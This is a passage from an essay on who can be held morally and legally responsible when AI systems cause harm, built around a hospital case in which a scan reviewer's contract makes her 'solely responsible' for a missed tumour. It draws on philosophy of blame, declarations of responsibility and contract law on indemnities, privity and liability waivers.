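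Some pleas, such as "He didn't know" and "He couldn't help it", remove resentment of a particular injury by showing that it did not come from ill will. The man is still a responsible person. Other pleas, such as "He's only a child", imply that he is not someone to resent in the ordinary way. The reviewer would use the first kind. A patient who hears about the 72 seconds may stop resenting her and start resenting the managers who never measured how many tumours the hospital missed. The contract makes little difference to either feeling, because a signature does not show how much anyone cared about the patient.

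Conventionalists count Strawson as an ally because he held that people can criticise particular reactions from inside the practice, but the framework as a whole "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification". He also accepted that the attitudes take different forms in different cultures. Victoria McGeer later compared being responsible to being fashionable, according to *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025). There are facts about what is in fashion at a given time, but nobody could discover them without looking at what people wear and admire.

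Realists count Strawson as one of their own because the pleas he listed are largely about knowledge and control. He made this explicit in a little-read 1995 reply, quoted in De Mesel's *Taking the Straight Path* (2022), where he says that we rightly judge an action only if the agent could have acted otherwise. The agent must not have been under overwhelming compulsion, must have had the resources and the opportunity to do something else, and must have known what he was doing. By these conditions, a reviewer who had no time to find the tumour has an excuse. De Mesel reconciles the two sides by using knowledge and control to help explain how the concept of responsibility works, and the reactive attitudes to help explain why we have it.

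Strawson's view fits poorly with the hospital's argument. Conventionalists think the rules of responsibility could have been different, but Strawson thought only the details could. He compared our commitment to the reactive attitudes with our habit of expecting the future to resemble the past, which we did not choose and could not give up. If he was right, a contract could not remove those attitudes or change whom they are directed at.

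### How a convention creates a status

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of convention in his 1969 book *Convention*. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in how members of a group behave in a recurring situation. Everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. All of this is common knowledge in the group, and some other regularity would have served too. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. To reconnect, one person had to ring back while the other waited, because both got an engaged tone if both rang. The residents settled on a rule that the original caller rings back, though the opposite rule would have worked as well.

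Hospitals have the same problem when a scan shows something worrying. The radiologist and the doctor who ordered the scan may each assume that the other will tell the patient. A rule assigning the task to either one would protect the patient if everyone followed it. Once a rule is in place, the person it names has a responsibility that she would not have had under the other rule.

Lewis's account fits the sharing of tasks better than the sharing of losses. Once somebody owes 2 million dollars, the hospital and the reviewer each want the other to pay, so they have no common interest in settling on just any rule. Quigley (2024), in *Compatibilism and Truly Minimal Morality*, draws on the political philosopher Gerald Gaus for a related point. Many rules of cooperation require people to do things that are not in their individual interest, even if everyone else complies. Gaus argued that such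 rules survive because enough people resent those who break them and will make some sacrifice to punish them. Blame would then help sustain other conventions, and not simply be a convention that benefits everyone who follows it.

John Searle explained how acceptance creates a status in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). A screwdriver works because of its shape, but a banknote works only because people accept it as money. Searle's formula is "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper from the official printer (X) counts as money (Y) in a particular country (C), which gives its holder powers such as the power to pay a debt. The hospital could likewise count whoever signs the report (X) as the person responsible for it (Y) in this hospital (C). This would not change the signer's eyesight, but it would give other people new claims on her.

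People can still be mistaken about a status. The community accepts a rule about which notes count as money, but whether a note meets that rule depends on its history. A forged note is not money even if it fools everyone who handles it. Nobody has to spend a genuine note for it to be money, so one that falls through the floor of the printing works still counts.

De Mesel and Heyndels, in *The Facts and Practices of Moral Responsibility*, draw a similar distinction for responsibility. Patrick Todd had asked whether severely mentally ill people would become responsible as soon as we started to blame them, if our practices fix who is responsible. They reply that practices fix only the criteria of responsibility, and the facts determine whether a person meets them. If everyone began to call chairs "tables", the word would change meaning, but no chair would turn into a table. Likewise, a community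 that systematically blamed the mentally ill would be using a different concept from ours.

This reply works against the hospital. If our practice excuses people who could not have known or done better, then blaming the reviewer for a tumour she could not have seen is a mistake by the conventionalist's own standard. Naming her in a contract does not make her meet the practice's criteria for blame. To avoid this result, the hospital would have to show that the practice itself lets a contract override the excuse.

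### From a community's rule to a private agreement

If two friends agree that a ten-pound note is worth fifty pounds, one may owe the other fifty pounds' worth of favours for it, but a shopkeeper will still give them only ten pounds' worth of groceries. The note's value depends on what people in general accept, so two people cannot change it for a third. If responsibility is conventional, it likewise depends on a community's practice, and it does not follow that the hospital and the reviewer can set it between themselves. Conventionalism even makes the hospital's task harder in one respect, because the patient, the courts and the reviewer's colleagues are part of the community and have not agreed to the arrangement.

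Transfers of property depend on social practice, though they may look like a counterexample. In his 1949 essay, Hart described a father who hands his gold watch to his son and says "This is yours". The words normally transfer the father's rights, and strangers who never heard them have to respect the son's ownership, because the community already has a rule that owners may give their things away. The rule has limits. The father cannot give away his neighbour's watch, and if he has pledged his own watch to a lender, the gift does not normally cancel the lender's claim.

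A conventionalist who wants to defend the clause therefore has to add several claims about the community's practice:

- It has a rule that lets people take on responsibility by agreement, much as owners can give away property.
- The rule covers what the hospital wants to move, whether that is payment, explanation, blame or punishment.
- It gives the agreement effect against people who did not sign, above all the patient. Otherwise, the agreement counts only between the hospital and the reviewer.
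- This agreement met the rule's conditions, which might include that the reviewer understood the job and was free to refuse it.

These are claims about what people do, and the evidence differs for each responsibility the clause might transfer. The claims are easiest to support for payment, since people often promise to cover one another's debts. The support is less clear for explanation, because a hospital can appoint someone to talk to patients, but a patient may still want to hear from the people who set the pace.

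It is hard to find a social rule that lets one person transfer blame to another. If a junior employee agrees to take the blame for a manager's mistake, the arrangement works only until other people find out. Then they blame the manager, and perhaps both of them for lying. Social practice is mixed on punishment. Lewis pointed out in a 1997 article, *Do We Believe in Penal Substitution?*, that a friend may pay an offender's fine but would not be allowed to serve the offender's prison sentence.

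The hospital might reply that practices change, and that if every hospital used the same clause for long enough, people might come to accept that whoever signs is responsible. In *Moral Responsibility and the Boundaries of Community* (1992), Marion Smiley argued that judgments about who caused a harm, and who is to blame for it, depend partly on what we expect of people in different social roles and on whom we include in our community. Smiley also argued that we mistake these judgments for discoveries about free will. On this view, if patients came to expect signers to catch every error, a missed tumour would begin to look like the signer's doing, even though the pace of work contributed just as much.

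But a clause that appears in every contract is not yet a convention of the whole community. Hospitals write it, reviewers may sign because they need the work, and most patients never see it. That falls well short of Lewis's condition that everyone prefers to conform if others do. Smiley's account also leaves room for criticism, because people who recognise that a judgment of blame rests on expectations can ask who created those expectations and who gains from them. *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* reports a similar worry from Jules Holroyd, who argues that Strawsonian conventionalism is poorly equipped to accommodate the standpoints of neurodivergent people. Reviewers and patients could make the same complaint about a practice that hospitals and developers had shaped.

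### A practice that blames the innocent

Suppose a community punishes the brothers of anyone who commits murder, and everyone there, including the brothers, accepts the rule. A realist will say that the community is mistaken, because the brothers killed nobody and could not have prevented the killing. A conventionalist of the simplest kind can only say that brothers are responsible there, just as certain pieces of paper are money there. De Mesel and Heyndels can add that the brothers are not responsible in our sense of the word, and that we would have reason to worry about such a world. This reply is better, but it gives the community no reason to change its rule.

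Geach tells a story about a community that punished even accidental killing with death. A man fell out of a coconut palm and broke a bystander's neck, and the dead man's brother demanded the culprit's life. The chief told the culprit to stand under the tree and invited the brother to climb up, fall off and break the man's neck. The brother declined, and the culprit went free. Geach concludes that the brother knew the difference between killing someone on purpose and killing someone by accident, although his moral code ignored it. Critics of such a code can therefore appeal to facts that its followers already understand, but they still have to explain why those facts should matter.

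The best conventionalist reply is that a practice can fail to serve its purposes. Quigley compares responsibility to humour. If everyone in the room is laughing, it is odd to say that a joke isn't funny, but one can sensibly say that it *shouldn't* be. Similarly, a critic can say that the brothers are responsible under the local practice but should not be. Quigley would keep only the practices of blame and punishment that a cooperative society needs and reform the rest. Quigley also says that punishing the innocent could never be fitting within a responsibility practice. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that practices fix who is responsible, since brothers don't count as innocent under a practice of punishing them. The objection to punishing them has to come from the moral case for reform.

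Manuel Vargas, who raised the problem of the callous manager, describes the purpose more fully in *Building Better Beings* (2013). He argues that practices of praise and blame are justified if, overall and over time, they make people better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. Blaming a reviewer for skimming her scans may make her and her colleagues more careful, but blaming her for a tumour nobody could have seen in 72 seconds is more likely to teach them that care makes no difference. Punishing brothers teaches much the same lesson, so Vargas can call the practice unjustified even if everyone accepts it.

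This brings back much of the control that conventionalism seemed to leave out. Blame can improve people's responses to moral reasons only if they can notice those reasons and act on them, which is close to what Fischer and Ravizza meant by guidance control. So Vargas and a realist would usually excuse the same people. They could still disagree about some individuals, because Vargas justifies practices as a whole. He could accept blaming people by the ordinary-prudence standard of *Vaughan v Menlove* if doing so did enough good overall, whereas a realist would still excuse anyone who could not meet that standard.

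The result also depends on which purpose one chooses. Medieval England put most men into groups of about ten and fined the whole group if it failed to produce a member accused of a crime. The fine gave neighbours a reason to watch one another, and they had at least some power to do so. Punishing a murderer's infant children has no such excuse, but it might deter a parent. If deterrence were the only purpose, a conventionalist might have to approve. Strawson complained that people who justify blame purely by its usefulness leave out something vital, namely the attitudes that blame expresses. (There is some dispute about how far he rejected usefulness, and McGeer (2014) reads the same lecture as partly consequentialist, meaning that it defends the practice by its results.)

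Vargas avoids the problem by saying that the purpose of holding people responsible is to make them better moral agents. But a community that punishes brothers may care more about revenge or family honour, and its practice may serve those purposes well. A conventionalist who says these purposes are wrong needs a standard that does not come from the practice. *What's the Relationship between the Theory and Practice of Moral Responsibility* gives theorists a similar choice between staying closer to what people actually do and finding a foundation that does not depend on it. A conventionalist who chooses the second accepts part of realism, because the community can then be wrong about whom it ought to hold responsible.

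Making someone pay may serve quite a different purpose from blaming them. A community might do it to compensate the patient, which anyone with enough money can do, or, as economists stress, to give hospitals a reason to take care.

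## Accepting responsibility in advance by declaration

The hospital's defence of its contract depends on a rule that lets people take on responsibility by agreement. Such a rule would give people what philosophers call a *normative power*, the ability to change what people owe each other, or what they may do, just by communicating the intention to change it. If accepting responsibility is a normative power, the reviewer may have become responsible for the missed tumour by saying that she would be.

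### Consent, promises and debts

Consent is the simplest example of a normative power. A surgeon who operates without permission wrongs the patient, but the patient's consent makes the same operation permissible. A promise creates a duty instead of lifting one. If I promise to help you move house on Saturday, I owe you my help, and only you can release me. Many acts change what people owe without exercising a normative power. If I step on your foot, I owe you an apology, but that duty doesn't come from my declaring that I accept it.

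Powers such as promising have limits. I cannot promise my neighbour's time without their permission. I also cannot promise to have been honest last week, because a promise can only cover future conduct. This second limit matters for blame, which depends on what a person did and knew at the time.

In his 1968 essay *Collective Responsibility*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg concluded that one person can take on another's liability but not another's guilt. A surety who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults. The debt can pass to her because anyone with enough money can pay it. But if the friend defaulted out of dishonesty, paying the debt does not make the surety dishonest. Someone who declares "I accept responsibility" might be agreeing to pay, as the surety does, or might be trying to take on another's guilt, which a declaration cannot transfer.

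### The blank check

The most direct attempt to make people responsible for AI by declaration concerns weapons. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined a military robot that chooses its own aims and kills soldiers who are surrendering. He argued that punishing the robot would be pointless because it cannot suffer, and that punishing an officer who could not have predicted the killing would be unfair. He concluded that armies should not use such robots, because someone must answer for war crimes.

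Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept both of Sparrow's points but think he missed an option, which they call "blank check" responsibility. Before the robots are used, a person of high military or political rank agrees to take the blame and punishment for whatever they do, as well as the praise if they do well. She must accept these terms to hold her office, and she gets its prestige in return. She need not have caused the harm in any other way. Champagne and Tonkens compare her link to the robots with the link between the word "chair" and actual chairs, which exists only because people agreed on it.

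They admit that scapegoating works by the same mechanism, but say that informed consent makes accepting responsibility in advance fair. The officer must have a suitable rank, know what the robots can do, and agree freely. If someone forces her to sign, she is not responsible, and the person who forced her arguably is. Assigning responsibility to an officer without her consent would still be unfair.

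They support the proposal with familiar cases. People who consent to take part in medical research accept some responsibility for what happens to them. A ship's captain accepts blame for the acts of her officers as part of the job. They also expect that a commander who might go to prison would make sure the robots behaved properly before she used them. In their view, the robots should not be deployed if nobody will sign.

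None of this shows that guilt can be transferred from one person to another. A patient who consents to an operation accepts a possible loss from complications. She may have no complaint if the surgeon was careful, but nobody thinks she is to blame for the complications. A captain usually trains and disciplines her officers, so blaming her for what they do may be a way of blaming her for how she commanded them. If she ran the ship well and an officer committed a crime anyway, we might expect her to answer for it, but we would not think her a criminal. The good effects are a reason to threaten people with penalties, but a threat can work even on people who do not deserve the penalty.

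### Kiener's two dilemmas

Maximilian Kiener, who holds that many people are answerable when an AI system causes harm, objects to the blank check with two dilemmas.

The first is about fault. Suppose that a robot kills prisoners although the commander took every reasonable precaution. For Kiener, she is not at fault, because a person is at fault only if she did something harmful or wrong without justification or excuse. Blame implies fault on all the main theories of blame. If blame is a negative moral judgment, nothing in her conduct warrants it. If it is resentment, it is misplaced. If it is a change in a relationship, such as ending a friendship, she has given nobody a reason for the change. Her declaration does not change this, just as people do not come to deserve hatred by declaring that they deserve it.

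Now suppose she skipped the tests. People can blame her for that, but they could have done so without the declaration. So the declaration either cannot make blame appropriate or is unnecessary. Kiener says the same about punishment, because convicting someone of a crime also condemns them.

He is right about the faultless commander, but too quick to call the declaration redundant in the other case. A declaration can create a duty, and breaching that duty can be a fault. A stranger in the park who doesn't watch your toddler has normally done nothing wrong, but a babysitter who agreed to watch him and stares at her phone instead is to blame. The commander likewise acquires duties when she takes charge of the robots: to test them and stop them if they misbehave. She still deserves blame only for failing to do things she could have done. Similarly, the clause can give the reviewer a duty to read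 each scan as carefully as she can in 72 seconds, and she is to blame if she skims.

The second dilemma concerns the law. Champagne and Tonkens could point out that criminal law sometimes convicts people without fault. Kiener replies that the usual reasons for this do not apply to the commander. No-fault offences are mostly minor and carry little stigma, whereas she would be answering for war crimes. They also usually place the burden of a dangerous activity on those who gain most from it, and the commander is not the main beneficiary of a war.

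Her consent weakens these objections, since she could have turned the post down. But she makes that choice once, before she can foresee what the robots will do, and afterwards she is as exposed as anyone else who is strictly liable. If she could instead decide each time whether to accept responsibility, the burden would be fairer, but she might refuse and leave nobody responsible. Kiener concludes that the proposal has to give her both more choice, to be fair, and less choice, to ensure that someone is responsible.

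Champagne and Tonkens have a fair answer to this dilemma. An army could ask the commander to accept responsibility anew before each mission, and keep the robots in storage if nobody accepts. The commander would then have a real choice, and no robot would be deployed without someone responsible for it. The reviewer's job is somewhat similar, because she can refuse to sign any report, and a report can't proceed without her signature. But this answer doesn't address the first dilemma, because accepting guilt 400 times a day makes a faultless person no guiltier than accepting it once.

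### Declaring oneself answerable

Kiener argues that people who were suitably involved can make themselves answerable for harm that an AI system caused simply by declaring that they are, even though they cannot make themselves liable to blame.

His argument starts from David Owens's theory of promising. Owens thinks promises bind because people have an interest in authority over what others owe them. If you promise to help me move, I can hold you to it or let you off, and that control is good for me in itself. You also gain from being able to give me that control, since giving it is one way to build a friendship.

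Kiener finds a similar interest in people who suffer harm. The patient with the missed tumour wants an explanation, but she also wants someone to owe her one. If someone does, the hospital has to treat what happened as more than a misfortune for an insurer to handle. She also gets a say in what happens next, because she can insist on an apology or decide that she doesn't need it. If the AI system has created a responsibility gap, as Kiener assumes for the sake of this argument, nobody owes her an explanation or an apology until somebody takes on that duty. They can do so by declaration, before or after the harm.

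Only some people can make such a declaration. If someone with no connection to the hospital announced that he took responsibility for the missed tumour, the patient would be puzzled or even insulted. Kiener therefore limits this power to people involved in developing or using the system. He suggests asking how close a person was to the harm and how much her contribution mattered. The reviewer was very close, since she was the last to handle the report, but she may have contributed little. An engineer who decided how large a shadow the system should flag was further away, but contributed more and could tell the patient more.

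One objection is that the declaration adds nothing, because a patient who badly needs an explanation should get one anyway. Kiener replies that needing an explanation does not by itself give her a right to one from any particular person. My neighbour may wish I had a duty to paint his house, but that does not give me one. Kiener adds that a genuine apology involves admitting responsibility, so a person who is not responsible can offer only regret. His reply is stronger for apologies than for explanations, because the hospital took the patient into its care, and that seems enough to oblige it to tell her what went wrong, whether or not anyone has declared themselves responsible.

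People may also prefer to keep quiet. Kiener thinks that decent people have reasons to come forward, and that doing so can be a duty if the harm is severe and nobody else could do it meaningfully. He would also let employers make answerability a condition of certain posts, because giving an honest account is a much lighter burden than punishment. A hospital could defend a clause requiring the reviewer to explain how she read the scan to any patient who asks, which is much narrower than "sole responsibility".

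### The Lorry Driver Paradox

A declaration has less work to do if the person was answerable already, and Kiener's later writing moves in that direction. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, begins with a puzzle about Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who kills a child through bad luck alone. Kiener calls it the Lorry Driver Paradox, a set of three claims that each seem plausible but cannot all be true. The conflict comes out if we put them like this:

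1. The driver is not morally responsible for the child's death, because he was not at fault.
2. He owes the parents an apology.
3. Nobody owes an apology for something they are not morally responsible for.

One could keep the first claim and deny that the driver owes an apology. David Shoemaker's theory suggests this, since it treats people as answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the death doesn't reflect the driver's judgment. One could also reject the third claim and say that a faultless person can owe an apology, but an apology would then be hard to tell apart from "I'm sorry for your loss", which any passer-by could say.

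Kiener's solution is to reject the first claim. The driver is answerable on Kiener's test because he caused harm that he had a duty to guard against. Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability* because, like strict liability, it does not depend on fault. He can therefore explain what the driver owes the parents without implying that the driver did anything wrong. Kiener thinks the driver owes them an answer even if they already know that he drove carefully, because they are entitled to hear it from him. Tannenbaum, in *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame*, defends the related view that a person can be morally responsible for harming someone even though her action was neither wrong nor blameworthy.

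Strict answerability is also more lenient than strict liability. A driver who shows that he took care has given his answer, and nobody should then blame him, whereas a defendant under strict liability remains liable even if he proves that he was careful. The 2025 book draws on reverse burdens of proof in criminal law, which require a defendant to prove an excuse instead of leaving the prosecution to disprove it. Similarly, the driver must give the account himself. The reviewer would find this burden light, because the hospital's own shift records would show that she had 72 seconds for each scan.

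If so many people are answerable from the start, it is less clear what a declaration changes. Kiener now suggests that it permits others to demand the explanation from whoever steps forward, so they no longer have to pick someone arbitrarily. The book also discusses states that waive their immunity, which is a helpful comparison. Courts usually cannot try a foreign state, but the state can let a case go ahead. Its agreement removes an obstacle to the claim but doesn't change the facts behind it.

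This power is weaker than the one Kiener first defended, and more plausible, because it does not create responsibility where there was none. But it does little for the hospital, because the patient can go to the reviewer first but the managers remain responsible.

### The moral gambit

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard keep the more ambitious aim of making people fully morally responsible, which includes being open to blame. Their article, *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), proposes a "moral gambit". The people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon know that it may do things nobody predicted. If they go ahead, they accept moral responsibility for its unpredicted effects as well as the intended ones. Taddeo and Blanchard restrict the gambit to non-lethal weapons and want responsibility to fall on individuals, not on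 the organisations they represent.

They attach safeguards to the gambit. People must be able to interpret the weapon's behaviour and assess how predictable it is. Every decision to use it must follow a risk-benefit analysis and meet a test of necessity. Auditors must check the weapons and how the armed forces buy and use them, and there must be a process for finding mistakes and making amends.

Kiener's first dilemma applies here too. If the risk was reasonable and turned out badly, the people who took it can owe the victims an explanation and repair, but they are no guiltier than others who took the same risk and were lucky. If the risk was reckless, they deserve blame for their recklessness, whatever responsibility they accepted. Most of the justification for holding them responsible comes from the safeguards, which give them more knowledge and more power over the outcome. A developer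 who has tested a system thoroughly, understood its weaknesses and chosen to release it is a good candidate for responsibility even if she never made a declaration.

The philosopher Bartek Chomanski doubts that real institutions would hold anyone to such a declaration. He imagines Jay, a senior officer who accepts responsibility in advance for a weapon that then causes serious damage. Jay is now morally responsible in theory, but Chomanski says that something important is missing unless Jay also faces some consequence, such as a legal penalty or damage to his career. Past conduct suggests that he won't. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted a tragic mistake, and in December 2021 it announced that it would punish nobody. People chose that target, so finding out who was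 involved was easier than it would be with an autonomous weapon.

Chomanski blames incentives. American commanders decide whether their own soldiers go to trial, and an inquiry may expose the commanders' own mistakes. Voters and politicians know little about military operations, and reporters depend on officials for information. He also raises the opposite worry, that officers who expected punishment would become too cautious. Critics say the same of the US Food and Drug Administration, which is blamed for approving a dangerous drug but rarely for delaying a useful one.

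The evidence about the armed forces does not fully apply to hospitals, where injured patients can sue. But it suggests that the same declaration of responsibility may ruin a contract reviewer and have no consequences for a general. The general belongs to the institution that would have to punish him, and it has reasons to protect him. The reviewer is an outsider, and the hospital gains by blaming her.

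### The edge of one's agency

The blank check and the moral gambit are arrangements for an institution to set up. Other philosophers start with what a decent person does after an accident. David Enoch argued in 2012 that Williams's driver is not responsible for the child's death when it happens, but that he can become responsible by taking responsibility for it, which he morally ought to do.

Enoch limits this power to what he calls the penumbra of a person's agency, meaning things she did not choose or control but that are still closely connected to her. The accident falls within the driver's penumbra, but nobody can take responsibility for the movements of the planets, which fall outside everyone's. Enoch did not write about AI, and "penumbra" is vague, so Kiener replaces it with his own test of involvement.

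Trystan Goetze applies a similar idea to computing, which he calls "moral entanglement". He argues that people who design autonomous systems are so closely connected to what those systems do that they should take responsibility for the harm even when they were not at fault, much as parents do when their child breaks something. He also distinguishes three senses of "taking responsibility", which can mean accepting fault, taking on new obligations, or carrying out existing ones.

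Only the first of these would require guilt to transfer from one person to another, and it fails Feinberg's test unless the person accepting responsibility was at fault. A parent who offers to pay for a window her child broke takes on an obligation, but not the guilt for breaking it. Goetze's account also suggests that the developer's engineers are more entangled with a missed tumour than the reviewer is, because they made the system and she only checks its reports.

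Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, apply this thinking to medicine, with a case close to the reviewer's. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record than his is highly confident that it is benign. He has disagreed with it several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. His decision seems reasonable, and nobody can explain the system's error, because even its programmers cannot interpret how it reaches its conclusions.

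Lang and colleagues use Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation" to describe what should happen next. A supererogatory act is a good act that goes beyond duty, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. Cohen meant situations in which a person must either perform such an act or do something wrong for which nobody could blame her. Lang and colleagues argue that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and the companies that employ them should willingly take on some responsibility for harm that is not their fault, and share it so that no single person carries it all. If people do this, they think, doctors may use systems that nobody can interpret.

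As the proposal describes them, these people take on responsibility for things for which they are not, strictly speaking, to blame. The proposal therefore transfers answerability, and perhaps the cost of repair, but not guilt. It also fits badly with a contract. A radiologist who comes forward to comfort a patient's family may be going beyond his duty, but a reviewer who does so because her contract requires it is just doing her job. A clause that makes her solely responsible also prevents responsibility from being shared.

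### Office-holders and contract workers

Suppose the hospital's medical director, instead of the reviewer, signs a statement accepting responsibility for every report the system drafts. She can order a study of missed tumours, give reviewers five minutes for each scan, or switch the system off. Because she has these powers, she can carry out the duties she takes on by signing, and she can deserve blame if she never orders the study.

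The reviewer can refuse to sign a report, but she has none of these powers. *No One to Blame* (2026), a study of how organisations using AI escape accountability, calls this "nominal responsibility", being responsible on paper without the authority to intervene. A job title does not show whether someone's responsibility is nominal. A medical director whose board overrules her on staffing may also be responsible in name only, while a senior contractor with the authority to shut the system down might not be.

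Prestige is a weaker ground for the distinction. Champagne and Tonkens treat it as the officer's compensation for taking on the risk, and it may make the bargain fairer. But the reviewer also receives wages for signing. If compensation were enough to make a faultless person guilty, a hospital could make a faultless reviewer guilty by paying her for a shift. Rank matters because of the power and information that come with it, and because a person of high rank can more easily turn down a bad bargain.

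Holding an office can expose someone to a sanction that falls between debt and guilt. Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary in 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, and an official inquiry later found no reason to blame the government for the invasion. People can accept that a minister or a medical director should step down after a disaster without thinking that she caused it, because she took the post on the understanding that she might have to. Her consent might justify her resignation, since losing an office in this way need not condemn her. It cannot justify imprisoning her in the same way, because prison does condemn the person sent there.

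A debt is easier to transfer, and here the contract worker's acceptance can count as much as the director's. The reviewer can promise to cover the patient's 2 million dollars, just as she could guarantee a friend's loan. Whether she made the promise freely and whether the law should protect her from it are separate questions. But a guarantee normally makes a second person liable without releasing the borrower, whereas the hospital is trying to avoid owing the money at all by naming the reviewer as solely responsible.

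## What a contract can shift and whom it binds

Naming the reviewer as the liable party in her contract may not free the hospital from liability. The contract's effect depends on the kind of promise it contains and on who agreed to it. A&O Shearman reports that the UK taskforce expects companies that build and use AI to divide liability among themselves mainly by contract.

### Exclusions, caps, indemnities and insurance

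An exclusion clause removes a liability that one party would otherwise have to the other. If the developer's contract with the hospital excludes liability for missed tumours, the hospital has no claim against the developer for this one.

A liability cap leaves the claim in place but limits how much the claimant can recover. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reports in its entry *OpenAI Business Terms* that OpenAI's business customers can recover at most what they paid in the previous twelve months, and nothing for lost profits.

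If the reviewer has promised the hospital an indemnity, the hospital pays the patient and then asks the reviewer to reimburse it.

Insurance works much the same way, except that the insurer charges a premium and can spread the cost of a missed tumour over thousands of customers. After paying, an insurer can usually take over its customer's claims against others, which lawyers call subrogation.

The phrase "sole responsibility" doesn't mention money, so the hospital would have to persuade a court that it amounts to an indemnity. English courts have traditionally wanted clear words before making one party pay for another's carelessness. In *Canada Steamship Lines v The King* (1952), government employees repairing a shed with a cutting torch negligently set it on fire. The shipping company that leased the shed had signed both an exclusion and an indemnity in the government's favour, but the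 judges held that neither covered negligence. The reviewer could similarly argue that she accepted responsibility for her own mistakes but not for the hospital's decision to give her 72 seconds.

All four devices move only the duty to pay. A contract can also require the reviewer to keep records and meet the patient, but the managers still owe an explanation in addition to hers. Penalties are harder to pass on than damages. In *Safeway v Twigger* (2010), the English Court of Appeal held that a supermarket chain could not make its directors and employees reimburse it for a competition law penalty, because the law had imposed the penalty on the company itself.

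### Privity

Under the rule of privity, a contract binds only the people who made it. A taxi firm can agree with a driver that he will cover every accident, but a pedestrian hit by the taxi has agreed to nothing and can still sue the firm. Since 1999, English law has relaxed privity by sometimes letting an outsider enforce a promise that two other people made for her benefit, but their contract still cannot take away her rights or give her duties.

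The clause therefore does not bind the patient, who can still claim against the hospital. The hospital probably owed her a duty of care that it could not pass to a contractor, and if so, it will be liable. Its agreement with the reviewer matters only afterwards, when the hospital tries to recover some of the money.

### Following the 2 million dollars

Suppose the hospital is liable to the patient for the full $2 million and its clauses for recovering money from others are valid. The hospital pays the developer $120,000 a year, and their contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. The reviewer has promised to reimburse the hospital in full, but she has only $150,000 and no insurance.

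| | Pays out | Gets back | Bears in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $2,000,000 | $270,000 | $1,730,000 |
| Developer | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| Reviewer | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 |

The patient receives the whole 2 million. Although the reviewer was called solely responsible, she does not have the money to pay that sum. She loses everything she has, which reduces the hospital's loss by only 7.5 per cent.

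The cap makes a bigger difference than the clause. Without the cap, the hospital could have claimed a contribution, which lets someone who has paid the victim recover part of the payment from another person liable for the same harm. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 provides for such claims but lets the parties limit or exclude them by contract. If a court had put 40 per cent of the responsibility on the developer, the hospital would have recovered 800,000 dollars from it instead of 120,000. The cap shifts the other 680,000 dollars to the hospital without reducing the patient's compensation.

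A&O Shearman describes companies that build applications on somebody else's AI model as a "squeezed middle" if they cannot exclude their liability to customers and cannot recover enough from the model's supplier. The hospital is in the same position because the patient has a full claim against it, while its own claim against the developer is capped.

If the clause did bind the patient, only the reviewer would owe her anything. She would receive 150,000 dollars, or 7.5 per cent of her loss, and bear the other 1.85 million herself. The hospital would save 1.73 million and the developer 120,000. Without privity, two companies could leave an injured stranger with almost nothing by agreeing to assign liability to someone with little money.

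If the hospital had required the reviewer to hold a 2-million-dollar insurance policy and had paid her enough to afford it, the clause could have moved most of the loss to an insurer and spared her savings. But professional liability policies often exclude liability that a person takes on by contract and would not otherwise have by law. If a reviewer was not negligent, her policy might not cover the loss that the clause assigns to her.

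### If the patient signs too

A hospital could avoid the privity rule by asking patients to sign a release before treatment. Hugo Tunkl signed one on entering a hospital run by the University of California. It covered negligence by the hospital's employees if the hospital had chosen them carefully. According to trial evidence, he was in great pain, sedated and probably unable to read it. He later sued over the conduct of two doctors, and his widow continued the case after he died.

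In *Tunkl v Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court held the release invalid. A state statute already barred contracts that excused people from certain wrongs, and the court asked when a release for negligence offended the public interest. It described a business that:

- is suitable for public regulation;
- provides a service that the public badly needs;
- offers the service to anyone who qualifies for it;
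- has much more bargaining power than its customers as a result;
- uses a standard form and gives customers no chance to pay more for protection against negligence; and
- has the customer's person or property under its control.

A release can fail without having all of these features, but the hospital's had them all. The court also refused to distinguish between the hospital's own carelessness and its employees', so careful hiring did not make the release valid.

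The last feature connects the rule to control. A patient under anaesthetic can do nothing about a surgeon's carelessness, and the patient in the reviewer's case could not see how the hospital read her scan. The court did not object to people taking on risks in return for payment. California courts have since upheld releases for activities such as skydiving, which are not essential in the way that hospital care is.

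Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued in *Nudge* (2008) that patients should be free to give up the right to sue for negligence in return for cheaper care. They thought malpractice claims did little to deter bad doctors and that many patients would rather keep the money. If they are right, *Tunkl* forces many patients to buy protection they don't want. But a patient needs some idea of the risk to judge whether the discount is worth it. Someone in Tunkl's condition could not have judged this, and neither could a healthy patient if the hospital had never measured how many tumours its system missed.

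Under section 2 of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business in England cannot use a contract or notice to exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, however clear the term is or however freely the other person agreed to it. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 now contains the equivalent rule for consumers. For other losses, such as property damage, the 1977 Act lets a business rely on a term if it was reasonable.

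The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, expressly including software. Article 15 requires member states to ensure that no contract term limits or excludes this liability towards the injured person. The rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put them into national law. A scan-reading system that a hospital in Spain began using in 2025 would generally stay under the older rules.

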